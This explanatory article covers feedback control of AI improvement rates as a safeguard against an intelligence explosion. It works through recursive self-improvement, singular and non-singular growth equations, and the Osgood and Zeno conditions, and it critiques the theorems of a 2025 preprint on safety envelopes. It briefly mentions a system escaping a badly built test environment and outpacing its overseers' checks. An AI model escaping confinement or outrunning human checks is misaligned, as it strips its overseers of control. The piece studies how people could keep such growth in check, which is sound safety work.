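# Feedback control of AI improvement rates as a way to prevent an intelligence explosion

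## What does it mean to control the rate of AI improvement?

Rate control is a proposed safeguard against an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in the abilities of AI systems that help to build their own successors. Someone would continually measure how fast AI is improving and cut back electricity, computing or some other input whenever the rate came too close to an upper limit. Engineers already control boilers, engines and aircraft this way, but for AI development the idea so far exists mainly as mathematics.

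### The loop

The worry behind rate control dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. A later book excerpted on Bookmate quotes his claim that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Under rate control, people would instead have to supply the method of control beforehand.

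Good's argument describes only one of the many steps an intelligence explosion needs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at the research that produces the next. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and a "singularity" is the supposed end state.

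Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the process counts as recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that repeatedly helps to build its successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not reached that point by August 2026, because people still chose the research goals. Ord includes cases in which humans do almost everything. His broader definition is more useful for discussing control, because a control scheme that started only after people had left the loop would start very late. Parts of the loop already exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists AI systems that revise their own output, adapt the software harness around them, train on data they have generated and, increasingly, carry out AI research.

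*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the losses and delay in each pass through the loop. A more capable model makes research more productive, but only a fraction of the possible gain survives review, experiment, training and deployment, and that fraction produces a better successor only after a delay. Burtsev's reference scenarios set the delay at half a year, a figure that is plausible but not measured. Human researchers may stay in the loop throughout. A highly autonomous system whose results fail evaluation can contribute less than a team of people who efficiently check and absorb AI-written work. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time. His examples range from seconds for redesigning the software scaffold an AI agent works in, to months for improving how a model is pretrained, to decades for developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet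 lithography used to make advanced chips.

### Rate equations

Suppose for the moment that a single number, I, could stand for how capable AI systems are. (Which number to use is a hard question in its own right.) The improvement rate, written dI/dt, is the amount by which I rises per unit of time, and a rate equation is a rule that gives this speed from the circumstances of the moment. The textbook case is a population of animals, where each month's increase is proportional to the number of animals already there, because they are the ones that breed. For AI the rule takes this form:

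dI/dt = F(I, resources, control settings)

How fast AI improves at a given time depends on how capable it already is, on the computing power, data, energy and money available, and on any limits people have set, such as a cap on a data centre's power. The rate function, F, describes this dependence. Capability appears on both sides of the equation, which expresses Good's loop mathematically.

The type of growth then depends largely on how F responds to I. Growth is linear if doubling I leaves the rate unchanged, and exponential if doubling I doubles the rate. If doubling I more than doubles the rate, growth can become super-exponential, which means it eventually overtakes every exponential. Some super-exponential growth is also singular, meaning that, within the model, I passes every finite level before some finite date. The table shows one rule of each kind. In all four, I starts at 1 and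 initially rises at a rate of 0.1 a month.

| Growth | Rule for dI/dt, per month | Month 5 | Month 9 | Month 9.9 | Month 20 | Month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Exponential | 0.1 × I | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 0.1 × I × (1 + ln I) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 595 | 194 million |
| Singular | 0.1 × I² | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | no value | no value |

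In the bottom row, the singularity occurs at month 10. Capability reaches 100 about three days earlier, and the rule gives no value after month 10. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers expect the equation to fail sometime before the singularity, though until then it may accurately describe a very large rise in capability.

The third row adapts an equation that Ord uses to show that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming singular (ln I, the natural logarithm, keeps rising as I rises, but slowly). Much recent economic modelling excludes this possibility by making the rate proportional to some power of I, so that any growth faster than exponential is singular. A mathematical test called the Osgood condition distinguishes singular from non-singular growth, but early measurements are a poor way to tell them apart. After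 five months the last three rows lie between 1.6 and 2.0, although their later paths have almost nothing in common.

### Feedback control

A thermostat has all the parts of a feedback controller. The state is the quantity to keep within bounds, here the temperature of a room, which a thermometer measures. The controller is a rule that turns the measurement into an action, here firing the boiler below 19 degrees and shutting it off above 20. The boiler is the lever, which is what the rule can change. Delay comes from the radiators, which keep warming the room for some minutes after the boiler stops. The speed governor on a steam engine is more like rate control because it acts on a speed. Its weights swing outwards as the shaft turns faster, which closes the steam valve.

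Feedback control can work without a good forecast. A timer that runs the boiler for six hours a day suits only the weather its owner expected, whereas a thermostat corrects for an unexpected cold snap. Feedback is appealing for AI because nobody knows the function F, and the controller can work from the measured speed instead. It still requires a way to change that speed in a known direction, strongly enough and soon enough.

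Acting "soon enough" is hard when the process under control is itself a feedback loop. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder each time it goes round the loop, which takes about a tenth of a second if the two are thirty metres apart. An engineer has to turn down the amplifier before the sound has gone round too many times. If AI capability grows by 10 per cent a month, and evaluators and managers need six months to notice a breach and tighten a limit, capability will be 77 per cent higher by then, and higher still if the growth rate has been rising.

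The term for the limit, *envelope*, comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres within which it can fly safely. The pilot flies freely inside the envelope, but on many modern airliners, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, flight computers keep the aircraft from stalling and keep the load below the level that could damage the wings. A safety envelope for AI would be a ceiling on the improvement rate, written a(I) because it may differ between capability levels. The controller would have to keep dI/dt at or below a(I), and would otherwise leave development alone.

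Such a ceiling limits how fast AI capability rises without limiting how high it eventually gets. Even if nobody ever exceeds a limit of 10 per cent a month, capability can still rise almost a hundredfold in four years. But the ceiling could give people more time to prepare. Ord's account of the dangers of fast recursive self-improvement suggests why that time might be valuable. AI abilities could advance faster than safety research and faster than companies and society can deliberate, and larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

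Rate control differs from alignment, which means giving a system the aims its makers intend, and from confinement, which means restricting what the system can reach, such as networks or its own code. Limiting how fast a system improves does not prevent it from having bad aims or getting out of a badly built test environment. Conversely, developers might align and confine each model carefully and still find new models arriving faster than they can check them. Rate control also differs from a pause, because it lets improvement continue at a bounded speed instead of stopping it for a while. Ord lists "speed limits on capability increase per month" as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement, along with monitoring, human control, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. He does not work out how any of these would operate, because his subject is the dynamics of growth.

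### The proposal of 2025

Akbar Anbar Jafari, Cagri Ozcinar and Gholamreza Anbarjafari developed the idea most fully in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, a November 2025 preprint. They model capability together with computing power, data, energy and capital, and ask under what measurable conditions capability could grow without bound in finite time. Their main safety result is, roughly, that capability cannot grow this way if a policy keeps the improvement rate below a ceiling that satisfies the Osgood condition. Data centres also impose a ceiling, which they call the service envelope, because power, cooling, memory and bandwidth limit how much training a facility can do.

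Jafari and his co-authors sketch a controller that would monitor a facility's power, temperature, bandwidth and sustained computing throughput, along with an estimate of capability from benchmark tests. It could cap power, throttle computing jobs, limit incoming data, and impose an evaluation gate, a test that a model must pass before work on it continues. It could also change two training settings, the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment) and the learning rate (which governs the size of the adjustment). They describe controls of this kind as "directly implementable in practice" and say that their method turns engineering specifications into "mathematical safety guarantees".

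The guarantee excludes only singular growth, so growth like that in the third row of the table is still possible. It also holds only if the controller keeps the rate under the ceiling, which is the difficult part. The paper contains no experiments or simulations, and its case studies are equations solved or bounded analytically. It omits the details of the controller's design "for brevity". One limitation it lists is that its conclusions depend on the chosen measure of capability. It leaves random disturbances, competition between several developers and abrupt changes of AI architecture to future work.

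The paper is a preprint, circulated without having been reviewed by referees, and it contains an error that a referee would probably have caught. The paper notes that earlier drafts divide by the service rate where they should multiply, but its own rule for deciding whether growth is safe also divides by it. Taken literally, that rule would give a data centre with less power a higher speed limit, though the intended meaning is clear enough.

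Other researchers seem to have taken little notice of the preprint so far. Burtsev (September 2026) cites it once, still as a preprint, in a sentence about models of growth under limited resources, and does not assess it. Ord covers much of the same mathematics without citing it. Neither mentions a refereed version or a published criticism. But Burtsev's and Ord's own results bear directly on the preprint's assumptions, and they matter more to the argument about rate control than its reception does.

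Rate control could also remain viable if this particular version failed. Any form of it needs a limit that would leave people enough time if developers stayed under it. It also needs measurements of the improvement rate that are fine-grained and prompt enough to show when the limit is near. Finally, it needs effective ways to slow improvement, controlled by people who will use them even when a competitor might not.

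## When would growth run away to a singularity?

Whether a growth rule leads to a singularity depends on how long the whole climb would take. At capability I the improvement rate is F(I), so a small rise dI takes a time dI/F(I), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these times from the present level, I₀, gives the time needed to reach any higher level. Adding them up without end gives

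t* = ∫ dI/F(I), taken from I₀ to infinity.

Growth is singular if t* is finite. If the integral is infinite, capability may still rise forever, but it is finite on any given date. A rule whose integral is infinite satisfies the Osgood condition. Ord uses the opposite condition, a finite integral, and calls it the blow-up condition.

He adds that F must be positive at every level from I₀ upwards. If a rule gave rapid growth above level 100 but none at level 50, a system that started at 1 would never get past 50.

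As long as F is positive, I reaches any finite level in a finite time. The values of F on the way to a thousand or a million therefore affect when a singularity occurs, but not whether it does. Whether it does depends only on how F behaves as I grows without limit, which is why Ord warns that measurements over a limited range cannot answer the question. The answer is the same for capability and for its logarithm, because if one goes to infinity on some date, so does the other. Whether growth counts as exponential does depend on the scale, since exponential growth in capability is linear growth in its logarithm.

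### Power laws

Most recent models use the rule dI/dt = kI^p. The exponent p is the elasticity, the percentage rise in the improvement rate that goes with a one per cent rise in capability. When p is greater than 1 the integral is finite:

t* = I₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

With k = 1 per year, p = 1.5 and I₀ = 1, the singularity occurs after two years. Capability is 4 after one year, 100 after 1.8 years and 10,000 about a week before the end. The first doubling takes seven months, and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the two years. There is no singularity when p is 1, because every doubling takes equally long, or when p is below 1, because each doubling takes longer than the last.

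In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) writes the exponent p as (n + 1)/n. If capability and k both start at 1, the singularity occurs at time n. An exponent of 1.5 gives 2 years, 1.1 gives 10 years and 1.01 gives 100 years. In the model, any p above 1 produces a singularity, but it comes later as p gets closer to 1. Moravec recalls being surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce one.

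An exponent above 1 needs some justification, because ideas usually get harder to find. Ord traces much of the recent modelling to a theory by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on research labour, L, as well as on the ideas already available:

dI/dt = δ × L^λ × I^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β is positive, because the easy ideas are found first. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on I is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential.

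Suppose AI systems do the research, and I measures how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed stock of chips can then do more research as I rises, so L grows in proportion to I. The exponent p becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. For example, if λ were 0.8 and β were 0.3, p would be 1.5, as in the two-year case above.

In such a model, the amount of AI labour explodes, but the intelligence of each system need not change. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

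### Between exponential and singular growth

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, though not under a power law. One rule that allows this is dI/dt = kI ln I. With k = 1 per year, its solution is I₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential. A capability of 2 becomes 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. After ten years it has more than 6,600 digits, but it is still finite. Squaring the logarithm, which gives dI/dt = I(ln I)², is enough to send a capability of 2 to infinity in 1.44 years.

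The difference shows up in the time each doubling takes. In the table, capability starts at 2 and k is 1 per year.

| Rule for dI/dt | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 10th doubling | 100th doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 253 days | 253 days | 253 days | 253 days | infinite |
| I ln I | 253 days | 148 days | 35 days | 3.6 days | infinite |
| I(ln I)² | 263 days | 88 days | 4.8 days | 75 minutes | 1.44 years |
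| I^1.5 | 151 days | 107 days | 6.7 days | 16 billionths of a second | 1.41 years |

If I grows at the rate I ln I, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit even though its terms shrink toward zero, so the doublings together take infinitely long. If the rate is I (ln I)² instead, the nth doubling takes 1.44/(n(n + 1)) years, and all the doublings together take 1.44 years.

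Ord describes a family of rules in this gap. Multiplying I ln I by ln(ln I) gives a triple exponential, one more nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, and so on. None of these rules is singular, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity. The gap is narrow, but a growth rule could plausibly fall into it. For example, if I is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because researchers learn a little from one another, the result is I ln I. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is often associated with "the singularity", preferred this form because it never reaches infinity. But Ord concedes that a modest amount of duplicated effort, or of ideas getting harder to find, would push growth out of the gap. If improvement were continuous, he would treat the possibility as a minor one.

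### Two theorems from the 2025 preprint

Nobody knows the true F, so a useful theorem must use bounds on it. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) offers one theorem for growth at least as fast as some rule and another for growth at most as fast.

By Theorem 1, if the improvement rate is always at least kI^p above some capability threshold I₁, with p greater than 1, then capability goes to infinity in finite time. For a system already at the threshold, the power-law formula gives the latest date by which this must happen.

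For a system that starts below the threshold, the preprint prints this upper bound on the time:

(I₁^(1−p) − I₀^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1))

The bound is always negative. With k = 1, p = 1.5, a starting capability of 1 and a threshold I₁ of 4, it puts the singularity one year before the starting time. The proof sketch begins its comparison at the threshold and omits the time needed to reach it. The stated conditions also don't guarantee that capability reaches the threshold, because they don't restrict growth below I₁, where capability could stall. A correct version would add the time needed to reach the threshold, if the system gets there, to the power-law time from that point. In the example, the singularity would occur at most one year after capability reached 4.

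Theorem 2 applies when the improvement rate never exceeds m(t) × φ(I), where φ is a non-decreasing function that satisfies the Osgood condition and m(t) is a multiplier that can change over time, for instance as a company buys more chips. Under these conditions, growth cannot be singular. Dividing both sides of the inequality by φ(I) and integrating over time leaves the integral of dI/φ(I), from the starting capability to the present one, on the left and the accumulated total of m(t) on the right. By the Osgood condition, the left side would be infinite if capability were, but it cannot exceed the right side, which is finite on every date.

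The argument requires the multiplier m(t) to stay bounded over any finite period. If AI progress itself brought in the money and chips that speed up further progress, m(t) might also grow without bound in finite time, and the theorem would no longer apply. This feedback through resources therefore has to be included in φ or limited separately.

Jafari and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, but the two theorems do not establish that. The growth rule I(ln I)² leads to a singularity, yet neither theorem covers it. Theorem 1 does not apply because every power of I above the first eventually exceeds the rule, and Theorem 2 does not apply because the rule's integral is finite. This gap does not affect rate control, which relies only on Theorem 2.

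### Improvement in cycles

The last doubling in the table takes 16 billionths of a second, which is too short to train or test a model. A differential equation assumes that every small gain starts to speed up research immediately. Ord's main objection is to this assumption, because AI systems improve in cycles and the gains from one cycle cannot contribute to the next until they exist.

He therefore starts from a difference equation, in which capability jumps at the end of each cycle:

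Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ + f(Iₙ)

If f(I) = I² and capability starts at 1, successive cycles raise it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is double-exponential, but capability is finite after every cycle because each cycle only adds one finite number to another. The differential equation with the same rule and starting value would reach infinity after the length of a single cycle, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. A faster-growing f does not change this result. With f(I) = e^I, capability grows as a tower of exponentials that gains a level every cycle, but it is still finite after any given number of cycles.

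Counting cycles doesn't show when each one ends, so Ord gives the nth cycle a duration, the generation time Tₙ. The cycle's end date is the sum of the generation times through Tₙ. Capability at any moment is the level produced by the last completed cycle, so its graph is a staircase with steps of varying length. Ord calls this combination a time-embedded difference equation.

On such a staircase, capability can pass every finite level before some date only if infinitely many cycles finish before that date. Whether they do depends on how fast the generation time shrinks:

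- If every cycle takes six months, twenty cycles take ten years, and only finitely many ever finish by a given date.
- If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, the cycles keep getting shorter but the total time still has no limit. Ten cycles take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The number finished by any date is large but finite.
- If the nth cycle takes 1/2ⁿ of a year, the times are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. They add up to one year, so infinitely many cycles finish within it.

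Ord's Zeno condition requires the generation times to have a finite sum. It is named after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps. The borderline has the same form as the one for continuous growth. The sum is finite if the times fall as 1/n raised to any power above 1, but infinite if they fall as 1/n.

The gains must also add up to infinity, which he calls the boundlessness condition. This is easy to meet. Adding 1 in every cycle is enough, and so is adding 1/n in the nth cycle, even though those gains shrink. Adding 1/2ⁿ is not enough, because the gains never total more than 1.

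Under Ord's singularity theorem, growth of this kind is singular if and only if it meets both conditions. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many jumps occur before any given date, each of them finite, so capability stays finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, capability stays below some fixed level however many cycles there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish before some date, and capability passes every level before then.

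Two of Ord's examples show how sharp this division is. In one, the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies I by 2 to the power I. In the other, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to I. Starting from I = 1, the multiplying loop reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years, while the adding loop reaches only about 70 after half a century. Yet only the adding loop has a singularity, which occurs after about a hundred years.

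The examples also show why doubling time is the wrong measure for judging whether growth will reach a singularity. In the multiplying loop, the time needed to double capability falls sharply because each cycle contains more and more doublings, but the cycles shorten too slowly to meet the Zeno condition. A singularity requires the slope of the capability graph to become infinite before some date. Larger gains make each step on the graph taller, but only cycles that shorten fast enough can fit infinitely many steps before that date.

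The result also holds if capability rises smoothly instead of in jumps. Suppose the improvement rate today depends on capability six months ago. At the start of any six-month period, the past capability levels that determine the rate for that period are already fixed and finite. Capability is therefore finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. A fixed delay therefore excludes a singularity too. In Burtsev's delay model, the growth rate of a small gain likewise tends to a limit that falls as the delay lengthens.

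### Faster computers designing faster computers

Researchers have long known that if AI systems design computers, faster computers make those systems design faster, which could in theory drive the generation time to zero.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that a community of computer scientists of constant size halves the cost of computing every four years. He argued that once AI systems with the same capacity as that community have joined it, the cost should halve every two years. He expressed this in two equations. In the first, the community grows at a rate proportional to the money spent on AI multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage growth in computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Together, they make the community grow at a rate that rises with the square of its size,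 so its size becomes infinite in a finite time.

The date depends on a spending level, R. At R = 1, a year's spending would buy AI capacity equal to that of the entire human community if computing got no cheaper. Solomonoff puts the singularity 4.62 years away for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving his equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, and in the model no positive level of spending prevents the singularity.

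Ord reduces the idea to a series in which the first doubling of computing speed after AI takes over the work lasts two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four years. Each doubling is also one pass through the feedback loop, so the generation times meet the Zeno condition and speed rises without limit.

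Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, built a similar model based on the world's knowledge, W. Each fixed addition to W multiplies computer speed by a constant factor, so speed is e^W. When a constant number of unaided humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in the familiar version of Moore's law. When computers produce the knowledge, W grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = e^W with constants scaled to 1. Starting from W = 0, the singularity occurs after one unit of time, the value of the integral of e^(-W) from 0 to infinity.

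Later, as Ord recounts, Moravec found that such a loop can reach a singularity even if improvement is slower than exponential. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, it finishes its work in 1/n² of the time, and the total time for infinitely many generations is finite. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

### The shortest possible cycle

The four-year series also shows where the mechanism would fail. Its eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and its twentieth takes two minutes. People or machines would have to design, manufacture and deploy a new generation of chips in those two minutes. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought the scientific community was quite likely to grow a hundredfold before the equations failed.

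Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system better. An agent that kept rewriting its own software scaffold might gain something from each revision, but it would probably soon run out of useful revisions if the underlying model stayed the same. Loops that change the model, or the chips it runs on, take longer, and each seems likely to have some minimum duration. AI systems that speed up their own training might repeatedly shorten the time to the next model, but Ord expects that time to reach a minimum too.

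Any minimum cycle time rules out singular growth, however large each finite gain is. If no cycle can take less than a week, at most 52 finish in a year, and 52 finite gains add up to a finite gain. The total is still finite if the minimum is a second, though it could be vastly larger.

This weakens the guarantee in the 2025 preprint. Jafari and colleagues also begin with a system that improves in separate updates, and they obtain their differential equation by letting the interval between updates shrink to zero. They expect conclusions about runaway growth to carry over between the stepwise and continuous versions. If the interval has a minimum, however, the stepwise version has no singularity, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 does not carry over. Theorem 2 remains true, but the singularity it rules out could not have happened even without a controller.

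### What might happen instead

A minimum generation time changes the shape of an intelligence explosion without necessarily preventing one. Ord considers it quite plausible that each cycle would multiply capability by a roughly constant factor. Growth would then pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers do nearly all the work, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and the cycles get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is super-exponential.
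3. The cycles reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off, so that the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

If each cycle added 10 per cent to capability, for instance, six-month cycles would give growth of 21 per cent a year, and monthly cycles would more than triple capability every year. Growth is super-exponential while it speeds up from the slower rate to the faster one. The growth rate would climb less steeply towards the end of this phase, so a single super-exponential formula could fit only part of it.

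To model the ceiling, Ord subtracts a term from the exponential rule, giving dI/dt = kI − kI²/K. The term is negligible while I is far below K, but growth slows towards zero as I approaches K. The same method works for super-exponential rules. Ord does not assume that K is perfect intelligence. Neural networks might reach their limit well below what a better kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power, or the available training data might lack essential information. An explosion could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the system that started it.

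Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Ord's paper since the research organisation Forethought released it on 28 August 2026. Ord anticipates the most obvious reply, which is that an equation that fails before its singularity can still be a good model if its curve, often a hyperbola, fits a substantial part of the growth better than an exponential does. He accepts this point and acknowledges that his own classification has a similar weakness, because it sorts growth by what happens at infinity and he can only hope that the categories remain useful in a finite world.

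How far growth could follow a hyperbola depends on how long each feedback cycle takes. In the two-year example with p = 1.5, successive doublings take 7, 5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.2 months, and then less than one month each. If a cycle takes a month, then once capability has risen about 64-fold, the equation requires gains to feed back faster than they can. If a cycle takes a minute, that does not happen until capability has doubled 37 times, a rise of more than 100 billion-fold.

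## What conditions must a safety envelope satisfy?

A safety envelope rules out a singularity if its limit, a(I), satisfies the Osgood condition and AI development stays within that limit. Jafari and colleagues prove this as Theorem 5 of their 2025 preprint. The underlying growth rule F doesn't have to satisfy the condition. The result holds even if AI would otherwise improve at a rate proportional to I², as long as something keeps the actual rate under the limit.

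The argument is the same as for Theorem 2. Dividing both sides of dI/dt ≤ a(I) by a(I) and adding up over time gives

∫ dI/a(I), taken from I₀ to I(t), ≤ t

The left side is the time the climb in capability would take at the maximum permitted speed throughout. Development cannot go faster than that, so at least that much time must have passed. If reaching infinite capability would take forever even at the maximum speed, capability remains finite at every date.

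Theorem 5 also requires a(I) to be positive and to have no sudden jumps, but the proof works even if a(I) does jump. A regulator could therefore allow growth of 10 per cent a month up to some capability level and 2 per cent a month above it.

### Four sample limits

The same inequality gives the earliest date at which capability could reach any chosen level. In the table, capability starts at 1 and each limit initially allows a rise of 0.1 a month. The third limit is a version of I ln I, with 1 added to the logarithm so that the limit isn't zero at the start.

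| Limit on dI/dt, per month | Earliest tenfold rise | Earliest thousandfold rise | Earliest millionfold rise | Osgood condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 years | 830 years | 830,000 years | satisfied |
| 0.1 × I | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | satisfied |
| 0.1 × I × (1 + ln I) | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | satisfied |
| 0.1 × I^1.1 | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.2 years | not satisfied |

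The last limit would allow a singularity after 8.3 years, but it is stricter than the limit listed above it until capability reaches about 5 quadrillion. So we can't use the Osgood condition to tell which of two limits is tighter over the range people care about.

It also matters only if the limit is meant to be permanent. If a regulator replaced the I^1.1 limit after five years, capability could have risen about 9,500-fold by then, but it could not have become infinite.

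A limit proportional to I satisfies the Osgood condition, but one proportional to I^1.001 fails it. At a capability of a million, the second limit is only 1.4 per cent higher than the first, so no benchmark is likely to distinguish the two growth rules.

This is a good reason to choose a limit instead of estimating one. If a regulator sets the limit at 0.1 × I, the formula gives the limit at any capability level, however high. The preprint also proposes fitting the limit to past data by regression and then checking whether the fitted curve satisfies the Osgood condition. That check requires extrapolating the curve to infinity, which past data cannot justify.

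Whoever chooses the limit must also say which scale it applies to. Chess ratings, which Ord uses as an example for a different purpose, are logarithms of playing strength. A constant limit of 10 rating points a month would let a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent improve by about 6 per cent a month, so the same limit is proportional when measured in odds.

### Limits that change over time

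A limit that depends only on capability ignores how much power and computing developers have. Theorem 3 of the preprint therefore allows a limit of the form m(t) × φ(I), the same product as in Theorem 2, where m(t) might be the amount of training that a data centre's power and bandwidth can support. Growth under this limit cannot be singular if

- φ satisfies the Osgood condition, and
- m has a finite integral over every finite period.

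The same steps as before now give

∫ dI/φ(I), taken from I₀ to I(t), ≤ ∫ m(s) ds, taken from 0 to t

The right side works like an allowance that builds up over time, and the left side is how much of it the rise in capability has used. Reaching infinite capability would use an infinite allowance, but only a finite amount has built up by any date.

Theorem 2 requires m to stay bounded over any finite period. Theorem 3 requires only that m have a finite integral over any such period, so m itself may go to infinity. For example, 1/√(T − t) goes to infinity as t approaches T, but its integral from 0 to T is 2√T.

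Without some condition on m, the limit would not exclude any growth path. For any path, even a singular one, m(t) could be set to its relative growth rate, (dI/dt)/I. The path would then exactly meet the limit m(t) × I, in which the factor I satisfies the Osgood condition.

The two conditions are sufficient, but a limit can be safe without meeting both. If φ(I) is I^1.1 and capability starts at 1, reaching infinite capability requires an allowance of 10. If m starts at 0.1 a month and halves every year, the allowance never exceeds 1.73 and capability never gets above 6.7.

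That example has a ceiling because the total allowance is finite over all time. A finite upper bound on the rate is a much weaker condition, and it guarantees only that growth is at most linear. If the rate can be 0.1 a month forever, capability can rise by 1.2 a year forever. Jafari and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they add to Theorem 5 that capability stays bounded whenever a(I) has a finite upper bound. Ord correctly says that a maximum rate leads towards a diagonal line and a maximum percentage rate towards an exponential. A regulator who wanted capability to stop at 100 would need a limit that falls to zero there, such as 0.1 × I × (1 − I/100).

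### When capital runs away

The condition on m matters even though no real resource becomes infinite, because it is easy to write down an economic model that violates the condition, and the preprint contains one.

In its first case study, capital, K, pays for computing and grows according to

dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK

The first term is new investment and the second is depreciation. The exponent ζ is above 1, so doubling the capital more than doubles the investment, and capital can have a singularity of its own. If ζ is 2, r is 0.2 a year, δ is 0.1 a year and K starts at 1, capital becomes infinite after 6.9 years. (If K started below 0.5, depreciation would exceed investment and capital would shrink away.)

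Jafari and colleagues assume that computing grows at least in proportion to capital, so m(t) grows at least in proportion to K^α for some positive α. They conclude that the integral of m is infinite by the date T when their formula for capital reaches infinity. The condition on m therefore fails, and Theorem 3 no longer applies.

Even so, they say in Result A2 that capability stays finite if φ(I) = I^p and p is at most 1, because the integral inequality cannot force a singularity. That is true of the inequality used to prove Theorem 3, which only limits growth from above. But the preprint's case study also limits growth from below, by making the improvement rate at least m(t) × φ(I). Dividing by φ(I) and adding up over time shows that the climb uses at least the whole allowance. The allowance is infinite by date T, so capability must have passed every finite level by then, which contradicts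 Result A2.

A simple case makes the error visible. Let φ(I) = I, so that p is 1, and let m(t) = κ/(T − t), where κ is a positive constant. The solution is

I(t) = I₀ × (T/(T − t))^κ

This curve goes to infinity at T. With κ = 1, T = 10 months and I₀ = 1, the singular rule dI/dt = 0.1 × I² produces the same curve.

A smaller p delays the rise but doesn't remove the singularity. With p = 0.5 and the same m, capability is still only about 91 with one second left in the tenth month, yet it becomes infinite when the month ends. Capability becomes infinite even with p = 0, where it doesn't speed up its own improvement.

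The case study also needs ζ to be at most 1 + α, an assumption that Jafari and colleagues don't state. Otherwise the integral of m is finite. Surprisingly, a higher ζ can be safer. Suppose m is proportional to capital, so that α is 1. As capital nears its singularity at date T, it grows like 1/(T − t) if ζ is 2, but like 1/√(T − t) if ζ is 3. More of the second curve's rise comes just before T, and the area under it is finite. Capital would then become infinite while capability was still finite, and the model doesn't describe what would happen next. Result A2 still holds in that case, but only up to T.

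In this model, capital undergoes runaway growth without any contribution from AI. Such growth could also occur because AI pays for the capital. Ord cites a similar case, economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and economic growth over a million years, in which feedback between the two produces hyperbolic growth.

Suppose the improvement rate also depends on capital and equals K × I, where K is capital and I is capability. Revenue from AI buys more chips, so capital grows at a rate equal to I. If K starts at 1 and I at 0.5, both become infinite after two years. Anyone who measured the effect of capability on the improvement rate with capital held fixed would find that the two are proportional, an elasticity of exactly 1, and might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

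### Limits on finance

Theorem 4 of the preprint deals with this feedback by separating runaway from safer growth using a total elasticity, which adds to p the extra growth that comes from computing, data and energy as capital accumulates. The theorem also includes financing limits under which capital can grow at most exponentially.

The limits on financing would restore the guarantee. If capital K grows no faster than e^(gt), and m is proportional to K^α, then m grows no faster than e^(αgt). The integral of that exponential is finite over any finite period, though it becomes large over a long one. If φ also satisfies the Osgood condition, this rules out a singularity.

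It allows extremely fast growth. Suppose φ(I) = I, and m starts at 0.5 a year and doubles every year as capital doubles. The limit would then let capability rise 156-fold in three years and about 5 billion-fold in five.

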